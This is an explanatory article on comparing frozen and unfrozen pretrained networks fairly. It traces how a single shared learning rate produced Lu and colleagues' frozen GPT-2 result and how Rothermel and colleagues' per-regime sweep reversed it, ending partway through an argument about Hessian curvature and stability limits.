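# Fair hyperparameter tuning and seed reporting when comparing frozen and unfrozen neural networks

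## Frozen and unfrozen networks, and what a comparison between them measures

A neural network trained on one task can be the starting point for another. An engineer can freeze the network, keeping most of its weights fixed and training only a small part, or leave it unfrozen, letting training change every weight. Freezing saves memory and storage, and it limits how far the network can move from its earlier state. Researchers using the same network and the same data have reached opposite conclusions about whether freezing also reduces accuracy, because their results also depend on how they set up and selected their training runs.

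### What training changes

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of an image's pixels, into a prediction by passing it through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Training algorithms adjust these weights when the network makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

The adjustment works in small steps. The training program takes a batch of examples, measures the network's error on them, and calculates for each weight how the error would change if that weight rose slightly. That quantity is the gradient. The program then moves the weight the other way:

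new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls the learning rate "a multiplier" on how much each step changes each weight. If a weight is 0.500 and its gradient is 2, a learning rate of 0.001 moves the weight to 0.498, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves it to 0.300. If the learning rate is too low, training makes little progress in the time available. If it is too high, the steps overshoot and the error can grow without limit. Adam, a common training algorithm, first rescales each gradient using its recent history, but the learning rate still multiplies the result.

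Freezing a weight means not updating it during the new training. The network still uses the weight's value from the start of that training to compute every prediction.

That value usually comes from pretraining, a long first round of training on a large general dataset, which is often unlabeled. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) describes self-supervised pretraining, in which the training task comes from the data itself, for example reconstructing the hidden part of an image. OpenAI pretrained GPT-2, a language model it released in 2019, to predict the next word of web text. A developer can then fine-tune a pretrained network, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for the new task, or use it unchanged to extract features. The alternative to pretrained weights is random ones.

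Hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the batch size, are settings that someone chooses before training starts. A configuration is one full set of hyperparameter values, and a run is one training of one configuration. A number called the seed determines the random choices in a run, which are the starting values of any new weights and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights and usually slightly different scores.

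Networks are scored on data that was not used to update them. Researchers usually divide the data into a training set for the updates, a validation set for choosing configurations and stopping points, and a test set for estimating the chosen network's performance. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, followed this practice with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained on 40,000 of its 50,000 training images, used the other 10,000 for validation, and kept the separate test images for the final figures.

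### From one trained layer to all of them

"Frozen" covers a range of training regimes that differ in which weights training changes and what values those weights start from. At one end, linear probing trains only a linear output layer, which converts the network's last internal numbers (its features) into class scores. This measures how much of the information needed for the new task the existing features already contain. *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Vision Foundation Models for Atypical vs. Normal Mitosis* (2025) used linear probing for this purpose on seven pretrained pathology models before adapting them more deeply. Because nothing before the output layer changes, a program can compute the features once and store them, which makes linear probing very fast.

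A network can also be partly frozen. *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether GPT-2, a network pretrained on language, could handle images, arithmetic expressions and proteins. GPT-2 is a transformer, a network whose attention layers pass information between positions in a sequence and whose feedforward layers process each position separately. Lu and colleagues froze both kinds of layer and trained a new input layer, a new output layer, the layer-norm weights that rescale and shift the numbers flowing through the network, and the position weights that mark where each item stands in the sequence.

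Those parts are tiny. The base version of GPT-2 has 12 blocks and represents each position by 768 numbers, and a CIFAR-10 image enters it as 64 patches of 16 numbers each. The trained weights are then:

- output layer: 768 × 10 = 7,680
- input layer: 16 × 768, plus 768 offsets = 13,056
- layer norm: 4 × 768 × 12 = 36,864
- positions: 64 × 768 = 49,152

The paper prints the last two products as 36,684 and 49,512, with digits swapped. The sum is 106,752 out of about 124 million parameters, or 0.086%, so more than 99.9% of the network keeps its values from language training.

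Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also freezes all the pretrained weights, and trains small matrices added beside them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, replace a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. The shared narrow dimension is the rank. B starts at zero, so the adapted network initially computes the same outputs as the pretrained one. In GPT-2 base, a square attention matrix has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights, while a rank-4 pair has 2 × 768 × 4 = 6,144. Hu and colleagues usually adapt the query and value matrices in each block's attention layer. Over 12 blocks, that makes 24 adapted matrices and 147,456 trained weights.

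At the far end sits full fine-tuning, where training changes everything.

| Regime on GPT-2 base, CIFAR-10 | Trained weights |
|---|---|
| Linear output layer only | 7,680 |
| Input, output, layer-norm and position weights | 106,752 |
| LoRA at rank 4 on query and value matrices | 147,456, plus any new input and output layers |
| Full fine-tuning | about 124 million |

Some regimes fall in between, such as training only the last two layers, which is 25 million of the 355 million weights in the medium-sized GPT-2. But the number of trained weights is only a rough guide to what a regime can do. LoRA and the regime of Lu and colleagues train similar numbers of weights, yet LoRA changes the attention matrices and so can alter how positions exchange information, which Lu and colleagues deliberately ruled out. As its rank rises, LoRA on all the weight matrices also approaches full fine-tuning in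 what it can express, which no amount of training on layer norms and position embeddings can do.

Training a few more parts of a mostly frozen network can greatly change its accuracy. When Lu and colleagues added trainable parts one at a time on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 25% with the output layer alone to 54% with layer norm, 60% with the input layer and 68% with positions. Such figures also depend on the training procedure. On ListOps, a task of evaluating nested list operations, training only the output layer gives 15% in this experiment but 32.8% in another from the same paper, which treats the output layer as a regression on stored features. Both results would appear as "output layer only" in a summary table, although the training procedure accounts for a gap as large as many that researchers attribute to the choice of weights.

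### Separating pretraining from freezing

A frozen pretrained network differs from an ordinary network trained from scratch in its starting weights and in whether training can change them. To separate the effects of these differences, Rothermel and colleagues trained all four combinations: frozen pretrained, frozen random, unfrozen pretrained and unfrozen random. In the frozen random version, the attention and feedforward layers keep their random starting weights, and training changes only the small parts around them.

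That version still reached 61.7% on CIFAR-10 with Lu and colleagues' settings, against 68.2% for the frozen pretrained network. The 68.2% alone is therefore weak evidence that anything from language carried over to images, and the better evidence is the 6.5-point difference between the two. On Bit XOR, a toy task of comparing two short strings of bits, both versions scored 100%, so the comparison gives no information about pretraining.

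The four combinations also show what goes wrong when a study compares only frozen pretrained with unfrozen random networks. The difference between those two is a sum:

(frozen pretrained − unfrozen random) = (frozen pretrained − unfrozen pretrained) + (unfrozen pretrained − unfrozen random)

The first bracket on the right is the effect of freezing, and the second is the effect of pretraining. Suppose the scores are 70 for frozen pretrained, 76 for unfrozen pretrained and 70 for unfrozen random. Freezing lowers the score by six points and pretraining raises it by six, so the difference between frozen pretrained and unfrozen random is zero. A reader who sees only that difference might conclude that freezing has no effect.

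### Three questions behind one results table

Even with the right combinations in the table, "which regime is better?" has at least three meanings. Let A(r, h) be the average accuracy over seeds of regime r with configuration h. The tuned question is which regime has the higher maximum of A(r, h) over all sensible h. The default question is which has the higher A(r, h₀) at some customary h₀. The budget question is which has the higher A(r, h) at the h a search finds for it within a given budget.

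An invented example shows how much these can differ. It assumes that the accuracies are exact, and that a frozen run takes one hour and an unfrozen run takes three.

| Learning rate | Frozen | Unfrozen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (default) | 70% | 52% |
| 0.0003 | 71% | 66% |
| 0.0001 | 68% | 78% |
| 0.00003 | 63% | 75% |

The unfrozen network beats the frozen one by 78 to 71 with tuning but loses by 70 to 52 at the default setting. When tuning time is limited, the result depends on the search procedure as well as the number of hours, so a comparison has to report both. Suppose the engineer starts at the default and works down the table. In four hours, the engineer can finish all four frozen runs, with a best score of 71, but only one unfrozen run, which scores 52. The unfrozen network's best score rises to 66 after six hours and to 78 after nine, when it takes the lead. If the engineer had started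 at the bottom of the table, the first unfrozen run would have scored 75, and the unfrozen network would have led from the third hour.

A comparison of frozen and unfrozen networks also has to specify which resources it measures, such as storage, memory or training time. When Hu and colleagues applied LoRA to GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, the file for each adapted task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, a factor of 10,000. Training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, a factor of about 3.4. Training speed rose by only a third, from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens (pieces of text) per second on each processor. Someone who needs to store many adapted models may therefore reach a different verdict from someone who needs to train one quickly.

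*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) benchmarks image classifiers on clean pictures and on pictures distorted deliberately or accidentally. It adds up accuracies over six datasets and five kinds of test image, so a perfect score is 30. With 50 epochs of training (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the best fully fine-tuned network scored 19.79 and the best linear probe 9.13. With only 5 epochs, the best fully fine-tuned network scored 7.73, below the 50-epoch linear probe. Each combination of network and training method was tuned separately, so uneven tuning is not the obvious explanation. However, the last comparison does not match training resources, because the 50-epoch probe trains fewer weights while the 5-epoch full run trains for less time.

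Unequal conditions do not always invalidate a comparison. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, point out that a gain achieved with fewer trained weights can support a claim of efficiency. The gain does not by itself show which method can reach the highest accuracy.

A study can also legitimately compare the networks at default settings, provided it says so. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) ran full fine-tuning, LoRA and linear probing at settings chosen as representative, to see what fine-tuning ordinarily does, and states explicitly that it did not seek the best hyperparameters. Its settings differed between regimes, which shows that "default" is ambiguous. The word can mean one value shared by all regimes or the value customary for each. In the invented table, if unfrozen networks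 were customarily trained at 0.0001, using that value would turn their 18-point loss into an 8-point win.

Whichever question a study addresses, four choices can decide the outcome: the learning rate for each regime, the tuning budget for each regime, the data used to select the winning configuration, and the number of runs behind each average. Lu and colleagues' frozen GPT-2 result depended on the learning rate alone, and Rothermel and colleagues reversed it by trying other rates. Papers often leave these choices undocumented. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that introduce methods for training a small share of a network's weights. Only nine clearly documented repeated training runs for both the new method and its main rival, along with the uncertainty across those runs. Seven showed that they had chosen each method's learning rate from at least three candidates on separate validation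 data. Most of the others do not make clear whether they did this.

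## A claim about frozen GPT-2 models that depended on one learning rate

In March 2021 Kevin Lu, Aditya Grover, Pieter Abbeel and Igor Mordatch reported that GPT-2, with more than 99.9% of its weights frozen after pretraining on text, could classify images and proteins about as well as transformers trained from scratch on those tasks. That July, Danielle Rothermel, Margaret Li, Tim Rocktäschel and Jakob Foerster repeated four of the seven tasks at a range of learning rates, and the frozen network did worse on all four. Both groups used the same pretrained network and mostly the same data, so we can work out which of their choices produced the disagreement.

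### Seven tasks without language

Engineers usually reuse a pretrained network on data that resembles its pretraining data. In a blog post of April 2021, Lu and colleagues contrasted this with their own plan, which was to transfer a network's "intermediate computation modules" to data of a quite different kind. They suspected that attention layers pretrained on plentiful text learn ways of combining the items of a sequence that also work for pixels or amino acids. Lu and colleagues therefore kept the new input and output layers linear, so that almost all the computation had to take place in the frozen layers. They tested the network on seven classification tasks:

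- Bit memory: the network receives five strings of 1,000 bits, then one of them again with about half its bits hidden, and has to restore it.
- Bit XOR: the network receives two strings of five bits and has to mark the positions where they differ.
- ListOps: the network has to evaluate nested expressions built from operations such as MAX and MIN.
- MNIST: the network has to recognize handwritten digits, cut into 64 patches.
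- CIFAR-10: the network has to classify small photographs, again from 64 patches.
- CIFAR-10 LRA: the photographs are the same but gray, and they arrive one pixel at a time, as a sequence of 1,024 items. The task comes from the Long Range Arena, a benchmark for long sequences by Tay and colleagues.
- Remote homology: the network receives a protein's amino acids and has to pick its fold from 1,195 possibilities.

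Their main table compares the frozen network to a transformer and an LSTM, both with all weights trained from random starting values. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time.

| Task | Frozen GPT-2 | Full transformer | Full LSTM | Which full transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 100% | 100% | 60.9% | 12-layer GPT-2 |
| Bit XOR | 100% | 100% | 50.1% | 12-layer GPT-2 |
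| ListOps | 38.4% | 38% | 17.1% | 3 layers, score from Tay and colleagues |
| MNIST | 98.0% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 12-layer GPT-2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.1% | 70.3% | 73.6% | 3-layer GPT-2 |
| CIFAR-10 LRA | 38.6% | 42% | 11.7% | 3 layers, score from Tay and colleagues |
| Remote homology | 12.7% | 9% | 12% | 12 narrower layers, score from Rao and colleagues |

The frozen network scores higher than the full transformer on three tasks, ties on two and scores lower on two. Lu and colleagues called this "comparable performance" across all seven and took it as evidence that the frozen layers perform general-purpose computation.

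In a spring 2021 summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah called the paper "a pretty cool result" and repeated its comparison with training from scratch. Shah's one reservation was that the frozen pretrained network usually beat a frozen random one by only 2 to 6 points, so much of the performance might come from the design of the transformer itself.

### Unequal conditions behind the headline table

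Lu and colleagues trained nearly every transformer at a learning rate of 0.001, the default in their software. They used lower rates for remote homology, where the frozen network did better at 0.0001, and for the LSTMs, which they trained at 0.0003. They made no such adjustment when they trained all of a transformer's weights.

The networks also differed in depth. The frozen CIFAR-10 score of 72.1% is from a 36-layer GPT-2, and the fully trained score of 70.3% is from a 3-layer one. With the 12-layer network that Lu and colleagues used for the other tasks, the frozen score is 68.2%, which would have put freezing 2.1 points behind instead of 1.8 ahead. They disclose this in the text and explain that larger frozen networks kept improving, while larger fully trained ones tended to diverge or overfit.

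For three tasks, the full transformer's score came from other researchers' papers. Those networks had different shapes and hyperparameters, so the difference between the frozen and full transformers' scores on those tasks mixes the effect of freezing with the effects of everything else that varied.

Each accuracy also comes from a single run. Rothermel and colleagues had to guess this from the first versions of the paper, but Lu and colleagues confirmed it in the version they published in 2022 and gave the number of experiments as the reason.

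Their released code, *universal-computation* (2021), has no separate validation set for the image tasks. It scores MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on the official test images every 100 training steps. For ListOps and remote homology, it scores networks on the validation files and doesn't use the test files. In both cases, the same held-out set has to be used to monitor training and to report the result. By default, each check covers only 25 batches, or 100 images at the script's default batch size of four. An accuracy near 70% measured on 100 images has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points. The paper reports that the networks were evaluated on a held-out test set, but not how much of it was used. If the published scores came from checks of this size, a lead of 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 carries almost no information.

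A smaller difference from the paper is that the code passes each CIFAR-10 patch to the network as 48 numbers (16 pixels in three colors) instead of 16. This adds 24,576 weights to the trained input layer and raises the frozen regime's total from 106,752 to 131,328 trained parameters, still about 0.1% of the network.

Some of the inequality favored the full networks. Lu and colleagues did not tune the frozen network, except on remote homology, whereas Tay and colleagues had obtained their scores from "extensive sweeps" over hyperparameters, with separate settings for each task. The comparisons on ListOps and CIFAR-10 LRA were therefore between an untuned frozen network and a tuned full one. Lu and colleagues also said that they had chosen which parts to freeze in order to show what the language model already contained, and that anyone who wanted the best accuracy should train more weights.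 Their defense is reasonable for the borrowed baselines, but it does not cover the full transformers they trained themselves, which used the same default learning rate as the frozen network and were harmed far more by it.

### Unfreezing more layers at the same rate

The clearest sign of a problem was in a later table of the same paper, where Lu and colleagues started from the 12-layer frozen network and unfroze more of it.

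| Task | Frozen | + feedforward layers | + attention layers | + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bit XOR | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ListOps | 38.4% | 36.0% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| MNIST | 98.0% | 98.3% | 89.0%* | 93.1%* |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.2% | 76.6% | 47.7%* | 32.9% |
| CIFAR-10 LRA | 38.6% | 38.2% | 23.0% | 21.0% |
| Remote homology | 12.7% | 13.1% | 10.9% | 10.5% |

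Asterisks mark runs that diverged, for which the table gives an accuracy from before the divergence. The last column shows ordinary full fine-tuning of pretrained GPT-2, which more than halves the accuracy on CIFAR-10 and nearly halves it on CIFAR-10 LRA.

The drop from 68.2% to 32.9% suggests that the training procedure failed to find good weights, because the fully trained network could have at least matched the frozen one by leaving its pretrained weights unchanged. The drop does not show that good weights were out of reach, or that training destroys something valuable in the pretrained weights. Lu and colleagues partly acknowledged this. They wrote that they had added the layers to the list of trained parts without changing the learning rate, "although this is suboptimal", and they reported only that training the attention layers can lead to divergence.

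The feedforward column supports the same conclusion. Those layers hold about 57 million weights (2 × 768 × 3,072 × 12), nearly half of the network's total. The network with these layers trained reached 76.6% on CIFAR-10, 8.4 points above the frozen one. In a revision of 30 June 2021, Lu and colleagues reported that training the feedforward layers and only the last attention layer gave 80.0%. Their paper therefore contained evidence that freezing so much of the network lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10. The failure at a learning rate of 0.001 came from training all the attention layers together.

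### The same network at many learning rates

Rothermel, Li and colleagues explain in *A Closer Look at Cross-modal Transfer of Pretrained Transformers*, a 2021 workshop poster, that their check of this result grew out of work on transferring language models to other tasks. In that work, they found that they had to tune pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch separately. They then asked how much this mattered for the tasks Lu and colleagues had used.

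Rothermel and colleagues trained their four combinations of freezing and pretraining, all with the 12-layer GPT-2 design, on ListOps, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10 LRA. They tried learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and ran each setting with three seeds. They used validation data to choose when to stop each run and the best learning rate for each variant before measuring test accuracy. They left out the two bit tasks because the networks had already solved them, and remote homology because the released code did not yet support it.

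They also had to repair ListOps. The code kept only the first 512 tokens of expressions that ran from 500 to 2,000 tokens, and it dropped every closing bracket. Suppose the expression is [MIN 5 [MAX 2 7] 1]. It equals 1, because the inner list gives 7 and the smallest of 5, 7 and 1 is 1. Without closing brackets, the network receives MIN 5 MAX 2 7 1, which could equally stand for [MIN 5 [MAX 2 7 1]], and that equals 5. No choice of weights can recover the missing information, so the original ListOps scores are weak evidence about any of the networks. The faulty code came from the Long Range Arena itself, so it may also have lowered the full transformer's borrowed 38%.

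These are the test accuracies at each variant's best learning rate, with the standard error over three seeds:

| Variant | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 LRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen random | 38.9 ± 0.3 | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 61.8 ± 0.2 | 44.2 ± 0.3 |
| Frozen pretrained | 46.1 ± 0.3 | 98.5 ± 0.1 | 66.3 ± 0.0 | 54.7 ± 1.4 |
| Unfrozen random | 57.6 ± 0.8 | 98.7 ± 0.0 | 77.8 ± 0.2 | 62.0 ± 0.7 |
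| Unfrozen pretrained | 56.3 ± 0.9 | 99.0 ± 0.0 | 77.7 ± 0.1 | 67.8 ± 0.3 |

Both unfrozen variants beat both frozen ones on every task. The margins are large except on MNIST, where all four variants score at least 98%.

The ranking of the variants depends on the learning rate used to compare them. On CIFAR-10 LRA, the frozen networks lead at 0.001, which is at the edge of a steep drop in the unfrozen networks' accuracy. According to Rothermel and colleagues, any lower rate would have reversed the result, and their plots for the other three tasks show the same reversal. The ranking is even less stable on ListOps, where each rate they tried between 0.00001 and 0.001 put the four variants in a different order. Someone who tested only one of those rates would have seen a clear ranking and no sign that it depended on the rate. The unfrozen networks generally did best at much lower rates than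 the frozen ones.

This sweep is better evidence about the learning rate than a comparison of the two papers' tables, because Rothermel and colleagues also changed several other things, including the ListOps input, the size of the training set and the way of choosing a stopping point. Within their own sweep, these stayed the same, and changing the learning rate was enough by itself to reverse the ranking. It does not explain every difference between the two papers' scores.

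### What the correction overturned and what survived

Lu and colleagues had compared frozen networks with unfrozen ones and pretrained networks with random ones. The next table gives the differences in percentage points, all for 12-layer networks. Positive numbers in the second and third columns mean that freezing helped, and positive numbers in the last two mean that pretraining helped.

| Task | Effect of freezing, Lu and colleagues | Effect of freezing, Rothermel and colleagues | Effect of pretraining, Lu and colleagues | Effect of pretraining, Rothermel and colleagues |
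|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | +2.6 | −10.2 | +4.1 | +7.2 |
| MNIST | +4.9 | −0.5 | +6.3 | +0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | +35.3 | −11.4 | +6.5 | +4.5 |
| CIFAR-10 LRA | +17.6 | −13.1 | +2.5 | +10.5 |

The effect of freezing pretrained networks changes sign on all four tasks. On CIFAR-10, the frozen network goes from leading by 35.3 points to trailing by 11.4. The frozen pretrained network also trails in the headline comparison with a network trained from scratch, by 11.5 points on both ListOps and CIFAR-10, 7.3 on CIFAR-10 LRA and 0.2 on MNIST.

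In Rothermel and colleagues' experiments, which tuned learning rates for both the pretrained and random networks, pretraining still improved frozen networks on all four tasks, but the size of the advantage changed. On CIFAR-10 LRA it grew to four times what Lu and colleagues had found, because the frozen pretrained network gained 16.1 points and the frozen random one only 8.1. These gains support Lu and colleagues' remark that they had left the frozen network untuned. On MNIST the advantage shrank from 6.3 points to 0.5.

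Lu and colleagues argued that the transformer design was not enough without pretraining, partly because their frozen random network scored 91.7% on MNIST, no better than a linear classifier on the raw pixels. In the new experiments the frozen random network reached 98.0%, the same score as the frozen pretrained network in the original paper, so the MNIST result no longer supports that argument.

Lu and colleagues had already found some evidence of this in another experiment. They gave each layer random weights with the same average and spread as in pretrained GPT-2, which keeps the scale of the weights but discards whatever they encode. Accuracy rose from 91.7% to 97.2% on MNIST and from 34.3% to 37.4% on ListOps, most of the way to the pretrained scores, but fell from 61.7% to 56.5% on CIFAR-10. So at this learning rate, the scale of the weights accounted for much of the apparent benefit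 of language pretraining on MNIST and ListOps, but not on CIFAR-10.

For unfrozen networks, the benefit of pretraining is much less consistent. Pretraining adds 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 LRA and 0.3 on MNIST, but the pretrained network is behind by 1.3 points on ListOps and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. Rothermel and colleagues count the last two as ties. Pretraining on text therefore helps most when the attention and feedforward layers are frozen, a narrower conclusion than Lu and colleagues drew from their frozen networks.

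The sweep also changed three secondary findings. One was that freezing seemed to prevent overfitting. Lu and colleagues had noted that their frozen network scored about the same on the training and test images of CIFAR-10 LRA (38.5% and 38.6%), while Tay and colleagues' transformer scored 70% and 42%. With tuned learning rates, Rothermel and colleagues found a gap of 24 points for the unfrozen pretrained network at the end of training (91.0% against 67.0%) and of 2.2 points for the frozen one (55.6% against 53.4%). But the unfrozen network still scored 13.6 points higher on the test images. The frozen network's gap was small mainly because it fitted the training images poorly, and on ListOps it had the largest gap of the four variants.

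Lu and colleagues had also used shallow full transformers because deep ones trained badly. Rothermel and colleagues compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, a 6-layer network trained to imitate it. When both were pretrained and unfrozen, GPT-2 did better on all three image tasks, for example 67.8% against 65.5% on CIFAR-10 LRA. Once each network had a suitable learning rate, the unfrozen ones no longer had to be shallow to train well.

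The third concerns speed. Lu and colleagues had found that frozen pretrained networks converge in fewer steps than frozen random ones, and Rothermel and colleagues agreed. They also counted how many steps the unfrozen networks needed to match the best accuracy of the frozen pretrained network. On CIFAR-10, the unfrozen pretrained network took 43,000 steps and the frozen one took 380,000. Each step takes more time and memory when training updates every weight, so the saving in time is smaller than the almost ninefold difference in steps. Still, the frozen network would be faster overall only if each of its steps took less than about a ninth as long.

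### The correction by its own standard

Rothermel and colleagues criticized a comparison for fixing a hyperparameter that mattered, but they tuned only the learning rate themselves. They used Adam and a batch size of eight throughout, and they gave all four variants the same step limit on each task, which may have cut some of the slower frozen runs short. A different batch size or a longer limit could narrow the gaps. Either change seems unlikely to close the gaps of more than ten points on three tasks, but nobody in this exchange ran the experiment. The MNIST result is more fragile because the frozen pretrained network trails the one trained from scratch by only 0.2 points, and it is also unclear whether three seeds can support such a small difference.

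Two statements in their text do not match their tables, though neither error affects the main result. They say the unfrozen pretrained network leads by 4.8 points on CIFAR-10 LRA, but the table shows 67.8 − 62.0 = 5.8. They also say the unfrozen variants needed fewer steps than the frozen pretrained network on all tasks, but the table shows 190,000 steps on ListOps for both the frozen and unfrozen pretrained networks.

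Rothermel and colleagues concluded that training all the weights gives the best results, but they compared this only with training the small set of weights that Lu and colleagues had chosen, and tested nothing in between. Lu and colleagues got 80.0% on CIFAR-10 from a network in which they trained the feedforward layers and the last attention layer, which is higher than the 77.7% that Rothermel and colleagues got from training everything. The two scores are not directly comparable, because Lu and colleagues trained on all 50,000 images instead of 40,000, their code randomly crops, flips and rotates the images, and they had no validation set. Even so, partial freezing remains a serious candidate for the best approach on that task, and a tuned comparison would have to include it.

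The sweep also didn't test Lu and colleagues' comparison of pretraining sources, which depended on the rate of 0.001 too. A frozen network pretrained on images beat frozen GPT-2 on CIFAR-10, by 72.5% to 68.2%, but on remote homology it scored 7.5%, below the 9.3% of a frozen random network. Lu and colleagues suggested that proteins might resemble language more than images do. Each of those scores comes from one run, with one rate for all the networks on a given task. Giving each network its own rate changed a ranking of frozen and unfrozen networks, and it could also change a ranking of frozen networks whose weights are scaled differently.

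Remote homology is the only original task on which no one has challenged the case for freezing, and the only one for which Lu and colleagues lowered the learning rate. At a rate of 0.0001, unfreezing both kinds of layer reduced accuracy from 12.7% to 10.5%, a much smaller loss than on the image tasks. This result is equally consistent with the rate still being somewhat too high for the unfrozen network and with freezing helping on proteins.

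Rothermel and colleagues overstate the claim they refute. They write that the earlier work found freezing to give "superior performance", but Lu and colleagues had claimed performance comparable to training from scratch, and had warned that their procedure for unfreezing was poor. The experiments refute this weaker claim too, so the overstatement affects fairness to Lu and colleagues more than it affects the outcome.

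### The published version and later citations

Lu and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Their June 2021 revision added experiments and hyperparameter details but no learning-rate sweep. The peer-reviewed version, *Frozen Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Grover and colleagues, 2022), still reports "comparable performance" on all seven tasks and does not cite Rothermel and colleagues.

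Lu and colleagues' revisions both added and removed useful information. They now state that they used one seed, that they trained the full transformers with the same learning rate and batch size as the frozen one, and that they tried depths of 3 and 12 layers for the full transformers. They also acknowledge that the borrowed baselines were tuned more thoroughly. But they removed the table in which full fine-tuning drops to 32.9% on CIFAR-10, and kept only the results in which partial unfreezing helps. When they present the headline chart, they no longer mention that the frozen network's 72% on CIFAR-10 comes from 36 layers. Readers of this version learn more about the set-up than readers of the preprint, but are less likely to notice that something went wrong when all the weights were trained.

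Later researchers have cited Lu and colleagues' paper loosely. In *Learning Modality Knowledge Alignment for Cross-Modality Transfer*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) divide earlier methods into those that freeze the pretrained network and those that fine-tune it, and they put Lu and colleagues' paper in the second group. The trained layer-norm weights might just justify this, but the other methods in the group are quite unlike a network with 99.9% of its weights frozen. Ma and colleagues' own method ends by fine-tuning all the weights. They also argue that the benefit of pretraining depends on how closely the new data resembles the old, and they cite a 2023 finding that training from scratch sometimes beats ordinary fine-tuning. Both points are consistent with the uneven benefit that Rothermel and colleagues found for unfrozen networks.

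In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) mentions the correction, writing that learning-rate sweeps "narrowed the strong claim", but credits it to "Naik and Gupta (2021)", although the description fits Rothermel and colleagues' paper. Bektursun then tests the surviving half of the claim on a much larger network, the language model Gemma 4 31B. A frozen slice of its pretrained layers, with thin trained layers around it, copied strings of bits with an error of 0.181 per bit, where guessing gives 0.5. Two frozen random transformers of similar width had errors of 0.283 and 0.308. On a simulated task of moving cubes, a frozen pretrained layer averaged 60% success over three seeds and a frozen random one about 1%. Two of the pretrained runs peaked at 96% and 88%, and the third collapsed to zero.

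In these results, as in the earlier ones, frozen pretrained weights did better than frozen random weights. The results are not new evidence for the claim about freezing, because Bektursun did not unfreeze Gemma. On the bit tasks, Bektursun compared the frozen slice with a small, fully trained transformer, tried at two learning rates. The small transformer failed at recalling associated items, which the frozen slice solved, but it matched or beat the frozen slice on copying.

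## Why frozen and unfrozen networks need different learning rates

The same learning rate affects a network differently depending on which weights can change. Although using one rate for every network looks like good experimental practice, this is a problem for Lu and colleagues' comparison of frozen and unfrozen versions of GPT-2, which were trained at the same rate.

### The argument for a shared rate

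The argument for keeping the rate the same has four steps:

1. A controlled experiment changes one factor and holds constant everything else that affects the result.
2. Here, the factor is whether training updates the pretrained weights.
3. The learning rate affects the result.
4. Both regimes must therefore use the same learning rate.

A researcher who sets the two learning rates separately can also put more effort into tuning the regime they prefer, perhaps without noticing.

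In *Now We Know?*, Schindlegger, Bounegta and colleagues (2026) compared TerraMind and THOR, two networks pretrained on satellite data. They fixed every hyperparameter that was not part of a network's architecture, except the learning rate. They trained unfrozen networks at 0.00002 and frozen ones at 0.0001, five times higher, so that the new output layers would converge faster.

The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. The learning rate multiplies the gradient of every trained weight, so its effect depends on which weights are trained. A rate of 0.001 is therefore not equivalent in the two regimes, just as 10 milligrams of one drug is not equivalent to 10 milligrams of another. An experiment that uses 0.001 for both measures the effect of unfreezing at that rate, but it does not show which regime is better when each has a suitable rate.

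A shared learning rate can disadvantage either the frozen or the unfrozen network. On GPT-2, it hurt the unfrozen network. It may have hurt the frozen networks in *GEO-Bench-2* (2025), a benchmark of pretrained networks for satellite images. *GEO-Bench-2* froze the pretrained part of each network, kept all other settings the same as in its main experiments, and found a systematic drop in performance. If those settings include the learning rate, the frozen networks trained at a rate meant for unfrozen ones, and a higher rate might have narrowed the gap.

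### Curvature and the stability limit

How high a learning rate can go before its steps overshoot depends on curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as a weight moves. Take a single weight w and a loss (the error that training tries to reduce) of L = ½λw². The gradient is λw, the curvature is λ, and the loss is lowest at w = 0. One step of plain gradient descent at learning rate η gives

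new w = w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηλ, so w shrinks toward zero only if that factor is between −1 and 1, which requires η < 2/λ. With λ = 100, η must be below 0.02. A rate of 0.01 makes the factor 0, so w reaches the minimum in one step. A rate of 0.03 makes it −2, so w doubles in size and changes sign at every step.

In a network with many weights, moving one weight can also change the gradient of another. The Hessian is the matrix that records all these effects: the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which weight i's gradient changes as weight j moves. Its eigenvectors are directions of movement that do not interfere with each other, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of them. Every direction has its own factor 1 − ηλ, and the most sharply curved one becomes unstable first. Plain gradient descent is therefore stable only if

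η < 2 / (largest eigenvalue of the Hessian)

The loss of a real network is not exactly quadratic, so the Hessian changes during training and the limit changes with it.

### Why unfreezing cannot raise the limit

When an engineer freezes some of a network's weights and trains the rest, the frozen weights never change, so their rows and columns in the Hessian have no effect on training. Deleting those rows and columns leaves a smaller matrix, called a principal submatrix, which is the Hessian of the frozen network.

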